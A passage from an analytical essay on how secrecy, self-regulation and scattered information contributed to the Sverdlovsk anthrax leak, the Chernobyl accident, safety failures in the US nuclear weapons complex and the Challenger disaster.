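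In the 1950s researchers exposed monkeys to anthrax and found that spores could stay alive in their lungs for weeks. This finding was not a Soviet secret and would have corrected everybody's misunderstanding, but few people remembered it. Even the Soviet army seems not to have known about it. A general who took part in the cleanup told Alibek that they "couldn't understand why people continued to die."

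Secrecy still did the most to prolong the dispute. The autopsy evidence that could have settled it was in Sverdlovsk all along, where Abramova had hidden it. Meselson changed his mind when he saw it, and reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) that the victims had inhaled the spores. The intelligence agencies had been right about the source for more than a decade, but they had also believed reports of an explosion and of hundreds of deaths or more, for which investigators found no evidence. Outsiders in the 1980s therefore had to weigh a true account that included many false details against a false one that was consistent.

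### What the program learned

The Soviet program responded to the accident mainly by moving production. In most countries, an accident on this scale would have led to an inquiry whose findings other laboratories could read. In 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed a secret decree transferring the equipment for making anthrax weapons to Stepnogorsk, a remote Biopreparat site in Kazakhstan. The new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and later became Russia's president, said he had believed that the defense minister had scrapped the production line. He later learned that the laboratories had moved.

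Alibek took charge of the Stepnogorsk plant. In 1984 a colleague introduced him to Chernyshov, an expert on drying anthrax and the supervisor who had supposedly failed to record the missing filter. The colleague told the story in front of Chernyshov, who did not deny it. Chernyshov's superiors had never punished him, and nobody had told Alibek about his past before sending Chernyshov to work with anthrax again. Alibek experienced this directly, so his account of it is better evidence than his account of the accident.

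Another Sverdlovsk veteran told Alibek that, within a year of the release, workers moving containers of dried anthrax across Compound 19 hit a bump and one container fell open. The officer in charge closed it and had the area disinfected. Alibek argues that the cover-up "virtually guaranteed further disasters."

His own book complicates that claim. He says he tracked down what had happened at Sverdlovsk to prevent a similar accident, and that he applied some of its lessons in the plants he ran. Every senior official in Biopreparat heard about the release within a year. In 1981 a party official taunted the general who ran the military branch by saying that better barriers might have prevented it. The main lesson spread through gossip, but engineers could not reliably learn from gossip which filter had failed or why, and the surviving versions still disagree.

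People also hid accidents out of fear for themselves, not only because of official secrecy. Alibek once caught tularemia, a bacterial disease that his laboratory was turning into a weapon, after forgetting to take antibiotics following a leak. A general had come to investigate the leak that day, and Alibek told him he had a cold, then went home and treated himself with pills from a friend's wife. He was afraid of looking incompetent and of what his superiors would do to him.

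## Soviet reactor flaws kept from reactor operators

Operators in the Soviet nuclear power industry lacked vital information about their reactors, whereas the best-documented harm from secrecy at Sverdlovsk came after the accident, when doctors did not know where the anthrax had come from. Designers of the RBMK, a large reactor that only the Soviet Union built, knew that inserting its control rods could briefly raise the power in part of the core, but the operators at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine did not know this. On 26 April 1986, one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor began to break apart. Two workers died that night and 28 other people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

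In 1986, experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. Their 1992 report for the agency, *The Chernobyl Accident*, usually called INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It includes two Soviet reports from 1991, one by a commission working for the state safety regulator and one by a group that included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor. The second group had more reason to defend the design, so the two reports are fairly convincing where they agree about its faults.

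### Two flaws

The RBMK's core was a stack of graphite 7 meters high and almost 12 across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes running through it. The tubes held uranium fuel and the water that cooled it, which boiled into steam for the turbines. The graphite slowed the neutrons, unlike at Oak Ridge, where water made uranium dangerous by slowing them. The water in the RBMK affected the reaction mainly by absorbing some neutrons.

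The first flaw was that a rise in power could cause a further rise. More power boiled more water into steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so more neutrons were left to split uranium. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after the "voids" that steam bubbles make in the water. Other effects outweighed it in normal running, but not on the night of the accident.

A small fraction of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late, and this delay makes a reactor controllable. If the reproduction factor, k, exceeds 1 by more than that fraction, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. The designers had calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down, but later calculations, the first in 1980, showed that the loss would raise k by about five times that fraction. The effect was weakest with fresh fuel and grew as the fuel burned and staff removed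 extra absorbers from the core. The designers allowed this removal because it used the fuel more economically.

The second flaw was in the control rods. Most of the 211 rods entered the core from above. The upper part of a typical rod absorbed neutrons, and a length of graphite hung below it to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water both above and below it. When the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core while the absorber slowed it at the top. The rods moved at 0.4 meters a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push the water out.

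This did little harm as long as many rods were already partway in, because their absorbers began to slow the reaction at once. Operators tracked rod insertion by the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as much as all the rods then in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly at a margin of 30, slowed it weakly for the first six seconds at 15, and sped it up for the first eight seconds at 7. A low margin also made the steam effect worse.

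### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and the plant released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But the following year the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design and made the country's nuclear weapons, set up a commission that discussed the steam effect and whether the emergency rods could overcome it. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one until after Chernobyl.

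The regulator's commission concluded that these experts had understood that the design was to blame, but that nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants. Plant staff got a rule without the reason for it, the same approach the colonel at Oak Ridge had first wanted. Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, explained in Nuclear Engineering International's *How it was* that after the Leningrad accident, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, which was difficult in such a large core.

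### The tests of 1983

In November and December 1983, specialists measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a cut to half power might speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Proposals followed to redesign the rods and, in the meantime, to limit how many of them operators could withdraw completely.

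The design institute wrote to the plants on 2 February 1984. In a translation published by Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the disaster, the institute's deputy head called the effect "a known phenomenon" about which decisions had already been made. The deputy head wrote reassuringly that the emergency rods on their own had raised k by only 3 percent of the critical fraction, and that nobody had seen any rise when all the rods went in together, because a few dozen were always partway down. The institute proposed that operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core.

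Even that limit was too weak. It would have left 61 rods in the core, and 61 rods each inserted half a meter into a seven-meter core are worth only about four fully inserted ones. The regulator's commission calculated that the limit would have permitted a margin of three to five rods. Nobody added it to the operating procedures anyway. The IAEA's advisers found that people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and then forgot the matter.

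### What the crew knew

The operating procedures at Chernobyl treated the operating reactivity margin as a means of keeping the power even. They left it off the list of important parameters and set no minimum for it during a planned shutdown. No alarm sounded when it fell too low. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

On 25 April 1986 the staff began reducing Unit 4's power to test whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps running. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at about half power until late evening. At 12:28 a.m. on 26 April the power fell almost to zero, for reasons investigators could not settle. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reactor's power drops, was holding the reaction down, and the operators withdrew more rods to overcome it. They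 got the power up to 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 and decided to go ahead.

By then the margin was between six and eight rods, according to calculations made after the accident, but nobody in the control room had that figure. The test began at 1:23:04, and for about half a minute the instruments showed nothing that called for action. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button, for reasons the regulator's commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was rising too fast, and at 1:24 somebody recorded severe shocks in the log and noted that the rods had stopped before reaching the bottom.

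The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* reports that the operators seem to have believed the reactor was safe as long as the margin stayed above 15, however the rods were arranged. They let the margin fall below 15, but they had no reason to think that this could make pressing the shutdown button dangerous.

### How INSAG-7 revised the story

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident had resulted from an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. They conceded the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noted, but did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and prepared the agency's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) with the Soviet team. Nuclear Engineering International later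 observed that Western nuclear professionals, who were anxious to reassure the public about their own reactors, also endorsed the emphasis on human error.

The rod effect came to light through inconsistencies in the published figures. Some analysts could not reproduce the timing of the power surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for another mechanism and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had also withdrawn several accusations against the operators.

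| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorize this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
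| They let the margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than the advisers had realized |

The advisers still faulted the operators, calling some critical actions "most ill judged", above all changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years in prison, wrote in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that even the revised account was inaccurate.

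How much the rods contributed is also uncertain. In three Soviet computer models, power rose after the button was pressed to between 3.5 and about 80 times its starting level, and none of the models reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but said the question hardly mattered for judging the designers, because the flaw could have caused such an accident and had been known for years.

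### Secrecy, self-protection and inaction

State secrecy is the most plausible explanation for what happened after the Leningrad accident. Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II* that details of the accident's circumstances remain classified. But INSAG-7 attributes the Chernobyl staff's ignorance of the accident to poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants, and identifies no secrecy rule that stopped them from talking. The official cause of the accident was false and experts in the ministry knew it, which makes it similar to the story about contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk.

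Other warnings stayed inside the state. In May 1983 a KGB officer, Samoylov (1983), described the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants as the most dangerous in the country. He cited their lack of a containment shell, so sharing his report would not have taught operators about the rods.

Secrecy explains much less of why operators did not know about the rod effect. The letter of February 1984 listed several recipients by post box number, a Soviet way of hiding sensitive organizations, but the director of Chernobyl was on the mailing list, and one of the tests had taken place at his own plant. The information reached the plant's management but was not passed on to the operators in the control room.

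The designers also had an interest in playing down the flaws. The reactor violated safety regulations that came into force in the mid-1970s, but its designers left the violations out of the safety report, where they were required to list them. Until 1984 the body supervising nuclear safety belonged to the designers' own ministry. After the accident, V. P. Volkov, a group head at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to his director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the design, not the staff, had caused it. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government council that attributed the accident to the staff. At about the same time, officials announced changes that implied the design was at fault, such as doubling the minimum margin to 30 and keeping the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core.

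This is good evidence that self-protection shaped the story told in Vienna. Self-protection explains the 1984 letter less well, because there the designers told the plants about the flaw and proposed remedies. The larger failure in that case was the lack of follow-up. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* says that plans for upgrading the reactors existed but were carried out very slowly or not at all. Scientists from the Kurchatov Institute later admitted that years of running military reactors without accidents had wrongly convinced them that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

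Each group also lacked information the other had. The designers knew what the rods could do, but they had not done calculations for operation below half power, and they assumed that some rods would always be partway in. The operators knew they had withdrawn nearly all the rods at low power, but not why that mattered. The case resembles that of Novak and the guidance engineer, except that the designers knew which people needed their information and had already written to their managers.

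### What knowledge would have changed

An explanation would have been most useful before the operators withdrew the last rods. If they had known that a low margin could make the shutdown system speed up the reaction, they would probably have insisted on an up-to-date figure for it. When the power collapsed after midnight, they could have left it down and canceled the test. An hour later, an explanation would have helped much less. The regulator's commission thought, subject to further study, that from about 12:30 a.m. nobody could have used the emergency system without damaging the core. At 1:23, an informed crew might not have pressed the shutdown button, but the reactor would still have been unstable.

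The test's planners might also have learned of the danger by consulting the designers. The regulator's commission found that safety regulations did not require the plant to get the designers' approval for such a test, but the institutes' report cites a passage in the plant's procedures that seems to require it. A designer who read the plan might not have objected, because the plan called for 700 megawatts and the operators chose 200 during the night.

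Knowing about the reactor's flaws would not have removed the pressure on the operators to finish the test. Valery Legasov, who presented the Soviet account in Vienna, said they knew they would not get another chance to run it for a year. The regulator's commission described a system of bonuses and penalties that favored producing electricity over safety. The operators had also ignored the limit they knew about, the minimum of 15 control rods, although they might have respected it more if they had understood its purpose.

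Even a crew that obeyed every rule could have ended up in a similar position. The regulator's commission described a reactor running at full power with a permitted margin of 26. If a fault caused its power to drop automatically to 200 or 300 megawatts, the margin could fall below 15 in about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, which could have set off the same kind of accident. The dependable remedy was to change the reactor itself, and after 1986 engineers fitted rods that left no water beneath the graphite and added a separate set of emergency rods that dropped into the core in about two and a half seconds.

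## The US nuclear weapons complex as its own safety regulator

Until 1984 the Soviet ministry that designed the Chernobyl reactor also supervised nuclear safety. The United States also relied on self-regulation at its nuclear weapons plants, where the agency that ran them set and enforced the safety rules. In 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the Manhattan Project's plants. It produced the material for weapons, wrote the safety rules for producing it, and decided which facts about the plants to classify. The Energy Department inherited these jobs in the 1970s. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) notes that the law still describes the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the sites.

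Anyone outside who suspected that a plant was dangerous therefore had to ask its operator for the evidence.

### Which regulators stayed out

Congress decided in the early 1950s to keep military nuclear plants strictly separate from civilian ones, according to *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Physics Today, November 1988). Later laws created powerful safety and environmental agencies, but these had little authority over the weapons plants.

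| Regulator | Legal ground for keeping it out | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors | Its licensing powers did not extend to reactors that made weapons material | Still excluded from most weapons plants |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | The 1970 workplace safety law exempts working conditions that another federal agency regulates under its own powers | Still mostly excluded |
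| Environmental Protection Agency and state governments, for hazardous waste | The Energy Department read the 1976 waste law as exempting plants run under the Atomic Energy Act | A federal court rejected this reading in 1984, but states could not impose fines until 1992 |

The 1984 ruling concerned the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. It covered chemical waste, and the Department of Energy continued to regulate the radioactive part of its waste itself. The department's policy for its reactors was to match civilian rules where it thought them appropriate, but it also judged whether it had done so.

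### The Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium by irradiating uranium in reactors and then dissolving it in acid. This released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so by 1949 operators usually waited 90 to 100 days before dissolving the fuel. On 3 December 1949 they deliberately dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. They also did not use the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine.

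The Air Force wanted to practice finding Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. It agreed on a plan with the AEC and General Electric, which ran Hanford, and the plant released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 through its smokestack, probably more than on any other single day in Hanford's history. The fullest public review is the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel appointed by President Clinton.

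The planners had specified weather that would keep the gas off the ground. The actual weather did not meet that specification, but Jack Healy, a member of Hanford's radiation safety staff, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The gas hung over the area for several days, and radioactivity on plants briefly reached up to 400 times the level then considered permissible for long-term grazing. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, reported that the risk to personnel had been "negligible," but that the safety staff would resist a repeat.

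The safety staff knew about the release and helped measure it, but the people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Neither group knew at the time that children would get most of their exposure from the milk of cows that had grazed on contaminated pasture. Scientists worked this out shortly after the release. Healy later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly to the Green Run if he had known about the risk from milk.

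Nobody had yet discovered the danger of the milk, so no compartment was hiding it, but secrecy may have slowed the discovery. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, traveling with two security agents, visited local farms posing as an Agriculture Department specialist with a new instrument for judging animals' "health and vigor." He was actually measuring iodine in the animals' thyroids, and he took his readings while the farmers were looking elsewhere. Staff who had to work this way could hardly ask farmers what the animals ate or who drank their milk. It is unclear whether open research would have discovered the danger before December 1949.

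The Advisory Committee thought it reasonable to keep the purpose of the Green Run secret, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But the government can keep its reasons for doing something dangerous secret and still tell people about the danger. A warning to stay indoors, for example, would not have had to mention Soviet plutonium. The committee said it was not equipped to judge whether officials could have given such a warning without harming security.

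The motives for other decisions at Hanford were mixed. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about the public's reaction and feared that contamination figures would let an adversary calculate how much plutonium Hanford made. They published no figures or warnings about the fish until many years later.

### Two fires at Rocky Flats

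Starting in 1952, the Rocky Flats plant, just outside Denver, shaped plutonium into weapon parts. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and on 11 September 1957 a fire in one of the plant's buildings released some of it. Albright and O'Neill report in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats* that managers and the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the release but did not tell the public or Colorado's government. The federal government had not yet publicly confirmed that the plant handled plutonium. According to the Colorado Times Recorder (2023), the public did not learn what the plant did until 1969, after another fire.

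That fire, on 11 May 1969, was worse. Firefighters kept most of the plutonium inside the building, but General Edward Giller, the AEC's director of military applications, told Congress the next year that if the fire had been "a little bigger," it was questionable whether they could have contained it. In that case, he said, hundreds of square miles might have needed cleaning up.

The plant's emergency planner had told investigators that he needed no plans for damage outside the site because serious contamination there was impossible. He reasoned that if it were possible, the plant should not be where it was. Raymond Zilinskas made the same mistake about Sverdlovsk when he argued that no country would put an anthrax plant near a city.

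Albright and O'Neill blame the second fire on lessons ignored "in the climate of secrecy and over-emphasis on production activities." Of these two causes, production pressure explains the neglect more directly. The people who needed the lessons of 1957 worked at the plant where that fire had happened, for an agency that knew about it. For much of its history the plant also disregarded many of the AEC's own fire standards, though its managers knew them. Secrecy contributed by keeping state officials and residents, who had the most to lose, from demanding changes.

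In 1957 the government had a plausible security reason for silence, because confirming a plutonium release would have confirmed what the plant did. That reason had largely gone by 1969, but plant officials still resisted admitting that plutonium had escaped until independent scientists forced them to. Albright and O'Neill add that the government declassified details of both fires in the 1990s without harming national security. This is weaker evidence about the original decisions, since details that were safe to release in the 1990s may have been worth keeping secret in 1957.

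A decade-long study for Colorado's health department found that the releases had done little harm to people in the Denver area. Researchers studied the plant's workers separately.

### Savannah River in 1988

The chemical company Du Pont ran five reactors at the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina. By 1988 three could still operate, and they were the country's only source of new tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. Tritium decays fairly quickly, so warheads need a steady supply.

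On 7 August 1988 operators began restarting the P reactor after a four-month shutdown. Some of the large amount of tritium in the core had decayed into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons. The engineer who predicted where the control rods should be when the chain reaction began had not accounted for the helium-3 or for three rods that were still in the core. The operators noticed that the reaction had not started at the predicted point and told their supervisor, but they kept raising the power without telling Du Pont's managers or the Energy Department. The reactor could not sustain its power, and they shut it down two days later.

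Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the P-reactor at Savannah River had not been out of control and that nobody had been in danger. But they were worried that the staff had carried on without an explanation for the discrepancy. Peach (1988) said in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* that it was nearly three times the size that would have forced a commercial reactor to shut down if nobody could explain it. The Energy Department relied on Du Pont's account when it approved another restart on the day of the shutdown. The head of the department's local safety branch told the auditors that his group lacked the expertise to check that account.

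No secrecy rule had kept anyone from calculating the effect of the decay. A Du Pont physicist told the auditors that staff could have done the calculation if anyone had thought of it.

Outside advisers had less success getting information. The department had recently set up a committee to provide independent safety advice, and its chairman learned of the trouble a week late, from a newspaper reporter. Headquarters had its own safety representatives at the plant, but the local manager did not invite them to the meeting where Du Pont explained what had happened. He called this an oversight.

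In *Savannah River*, Alvarez (2022) recalls that he was working for a Senate committee during the Senate's investigation of the restart when someone slipped him a summary of 30 serious reactor incidents, compiled by a Du Pont supervisor in 1985. He and his colleagues made it the centerpiece of a hearing the next day, and a long run of front-page stories in the New York Times followed. The incidents included a 1960 restart in which operators let the power rise more than 12 times faster than was considered safe, and a 1970 accident in which rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor.

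Another Du Pont engineer had described an incident in 1965 in which a foreman tried to stop a leak by shutting off the reactor's cooling water. A senior supervisor intervened, and the engineer wrote that "one trained man stood between us and disaster."

Du Pont and local officials knew about these incidents, and the company's chairman insisted that it had notified the government's regional offices. But Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, told Physics Today that he did not remember hearing about many of them. Robert Seamans, who later ran the agency that came between the AEC and the Energy Department, suggested that local managers might not have wanted to worry their superiors, invite blame, frighten residents, or imply that the plants could not make enough material for weapons.

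The need-to-know rule is a poor explanation for Seaborg's ignorance, since supervising these reactors was part of his job. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) identifies a more ordinary cause, incomplete reporting. Staff had reported only 39 percent of significant reactor events to headquarters under the department's reporting rules. Contractors left out events they considered insignificant, and the department had no written procedure for checking their judgment.

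Officials could also keep a problem quiet without classifying it. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* describes an unclassified report by William Lawless, a department engineer at Savannah River, that criticized how the plant stored waste. His superiors never declared it final, so the department did not routinely release it. One superior said its information was too old and that Du Pont had already adopted several of its recommendations. Lawless objected that outside experts had lost the chance to evaluate the report.

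### Embarrassment and liability

The clearest evidence that officials used secrecy to avoid public alarm comes from tests of radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In 65 tests between 1949 and 1952, the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

A panel of outside experts reviewed the safety of the tests. At its first meeting, one member pointed out that prospectors with Geiger counters were combing Utah for uranium and might find the site. The panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, thought the health hazard was slight but public attention would be "most deleterious to the program." He later proposed a public announcement, presumably because he thought an accidental discovery would be worse, but officials refused.

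The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no document arguing that general public knowledge of the program would harm national security, but it did find officials citing fears of "public hysteria." The committee was cautious about the motive because it had no records of the decisions and because officials may have regarded the public's reaction as a security matter. Mark Goodman, who studied these releases for the committee, was more definite and saw no sign of a security motive at Dugway. He also writes that the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits.

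An insurance officer who reviews a document for liability risk has reason to withhold the facts that an injured worker or neighbor would need. Withholding them conceals a known danger, as did the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

### Reviews, a raid and a new law

The Chernobyl accident did more than any American accident to end the weapons complex's regulation of its own safety. Energy Secretary John Herrington ordered reviews of the department's reactors, including Hanford's N-Reactor, which resembled Chernobyl's in several ways. The reviewers found faulty equipment and "widespread complacency," and Herrington shut the N-Reactor down.

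In October 1987 a National Research Council panel reported that the Department of Energy's safety oversight was "ingrown and largely outside the scrutiny of the public." It counted about 200 unexplained reactor incidents. The general problem was therefore public knowledge a year before the list of 30 incidents caused an uproar. Energy Secretary John Herrington admitted in 1988 that the department had often neglected safety to keep weapons production on schedule.

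In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Physics Today predicted that it would work like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Congress gave it much less power. The Board can investigate and issue recommendations. The Department of Energy must respond to them publicly but does not have to follow them, as Weapons Complex Monitor explains.

The following June, the FBI raided Rocky Flats on suspicion of environmental crimes. Production stopped that year. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to ten offenses and paid an $18.5 million fine. Also in 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal sites for past violations of hazardous waste law. Congress responded within months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states impose such fines.

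The repairs have cost far more than officials first expected. In 1988 the GAO estimated that modernizing the plants and cleaning them up would take at least $100 billion. The Energy Department finished cleaning up Rocky Flats in 2005, but in the early 2020s it still reported an environmental liability of more than $500 billion, mostly for sites in the weapons complex. By then, a compensation program that Congress created in 2000 for sick nuclear weapons workers and their survivors had paid more than $20 billion, including medical bills.

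### The Safety Board in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in early 2025, and a departure in October left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review warned that after a year without a quorum the Board would be unable to issue formal recommendations. These are not binding, but without them the Board would lose its power to make the Department of Energy answer in public.

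The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was losing access to information, although the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access." In a July report to Congress, Lee (2026) listed eight requests that the Department of Energy had explicitly refused in six months and called the access problems the most significant in the Board's history. For most of three decades, she wrote, the department had cooperated fully. Now the Board could not review the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas.

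The reasons Lee reports for the eight refusals do not include classification. Officials called some documents "pre-decisional" or "intended strictly for internal purposes." They withheld a schedule of hazardous plutonium experiments in Nevada, saying it went "beyond the specific mission and operational focus" of the Board. In other reports, they blacked out whatever did not concern defense nuclear facilities, and Lee says this removed facts the Board needed to judge their safety.

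This applies the need-to-know rule to a safety inspector. An official decides which facts bear on safety, and the inspector cannot see the rest to check that decision. The Board's staff had attended some of these meetings for a decade, and a schedule of dangerous experiments is plainly relevant to safety, although the department could reply that its staff need to discuss unfinished plans freely and that the Board's authority has limits. The dispute was still going on in November, when Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported on the restrictions at the Nevada site.

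In August 2026 the department also revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and plants and canceled four others. It said it was replacing procedural compliance with accountability for results. A letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because the changes would end standardized reporting of accidents and injuries. The 1989 audit at Savannah River gives good reason to worry about letting contractors decide what is worth reporting.

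The Board can still publicize dangers. In June 2026 a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the Board told Congress it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. Most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules required. The public learned of this within weeks, whereas in 1957 people in Denver did not know that Rocky Flats handled plutonium.

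### Production pressure and the standards of the time

Much of the contamination would probably have happened without secrecy. Between 1944 and 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, about 80 times as much as in the Green Run, because its operators were hurrying to make plutonium and knew little about how to trap the gas. Civilian companies of the period were often careless too. By the early 1950s, a company with no official secrets to protect had buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State.

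A secret agency that regulated itself could still reduce a danger to the public. After the war the AEC reviewed Hanford's practices, and an advisory panel told it that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." By 1949, without an outside regulator to force it, the plant had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

The Green Run violated Hanford's own standards, so the standards of the time do not excuse it. The Advisory Committee concluded, in a passage reproduced in the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness*, that people who planned such releases already understood a duty to limit risk. The committee also judged that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the harm from "the initial secrecy, however well motivated," and later dishonesty, as quoted in *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (AIP's FYI,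 1995). This compares cancers with lost trust, so it is more a moral judgment than a measurement. But lost trust can have practical effects. The committee doubted that some residents near Hanford would believe any federally funded study of their illnesses, however well conducted.

Commercial reactors, which were unclassified and had an outside regulator, offer a better comparison for the 1980s. These conditions did not prevent a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the regulator tightened its requirements across the industry afterward. In 1981 an Energy Department task force studied the same accident and recommended that Savannah River's operators learn more about how reactors behave. The department's safety office had to repeat the recommendation in 1986, and in 1988 Du Pont was still developing a training program to match the commercial industry's.

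This suggests that isolation slowed learning, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from secrecy and how much from the lack of an outside regulator, since the commercial plants differed in both. The Navy's reactors are a somewhat useful comparison, because they were also secret and the program that ran them largely regulated itself. Some of the safety experts the Energy Department sent to Savannah River in 1988 came from the nuclear navy. According to Alvarez, they were appalled to see operators bypassing basic safety warnings.

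## The same blindness in organizations without official secrets

It is hard to tell from accidents at the weapons plants how much harm secrecy did, because the plants were also rushed and regulated themselves. Organizations without official secrets offer a comparison. If their people also fail to put warnings together, compartments may not be the cause of such failures in secret programs, even where the two occur together.

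### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor and hierarchy hide information even when nobody intends to conceal it. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Company managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

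Vaughan first assumed that managers had broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She later told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules." On earlier flights hot gas had damaged the seals more than the design allowed, but the shuttles had returned safely, and each time engineers and managers decided that the damage was acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, structural secrecy and schedule pressure helped the mistaken judgment persist but did not create it. Information got lost between work groups and on its way up the hierarchy, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

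No clearance rule kept the objection from them, and no rule stopped the engineers from analyzing their own data properly. The engineers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage mainly among the flights with damaged seals, where none was obvious. The presidential commission on the accident added the flights with undamaged seals. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

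### Turner's scattered warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already found a similar pattern in official inquiries into 11 years of British accidents. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he asked what "stops people from acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information" (quoted in ccrm90's *Disaster Incubation*). His answer was that disasters incubate. Warning signs build up for years, but they are scattered among different groups, misread or gradually accepted as normal.

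Turner called one part of this the "variable disjunction of information," meaning that several groups deal with the same problem but have different information about it, so they understand it differently. According to passages his widow wrote in Management-Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, he expected this when a problem was vague and people had no routine for solving it.

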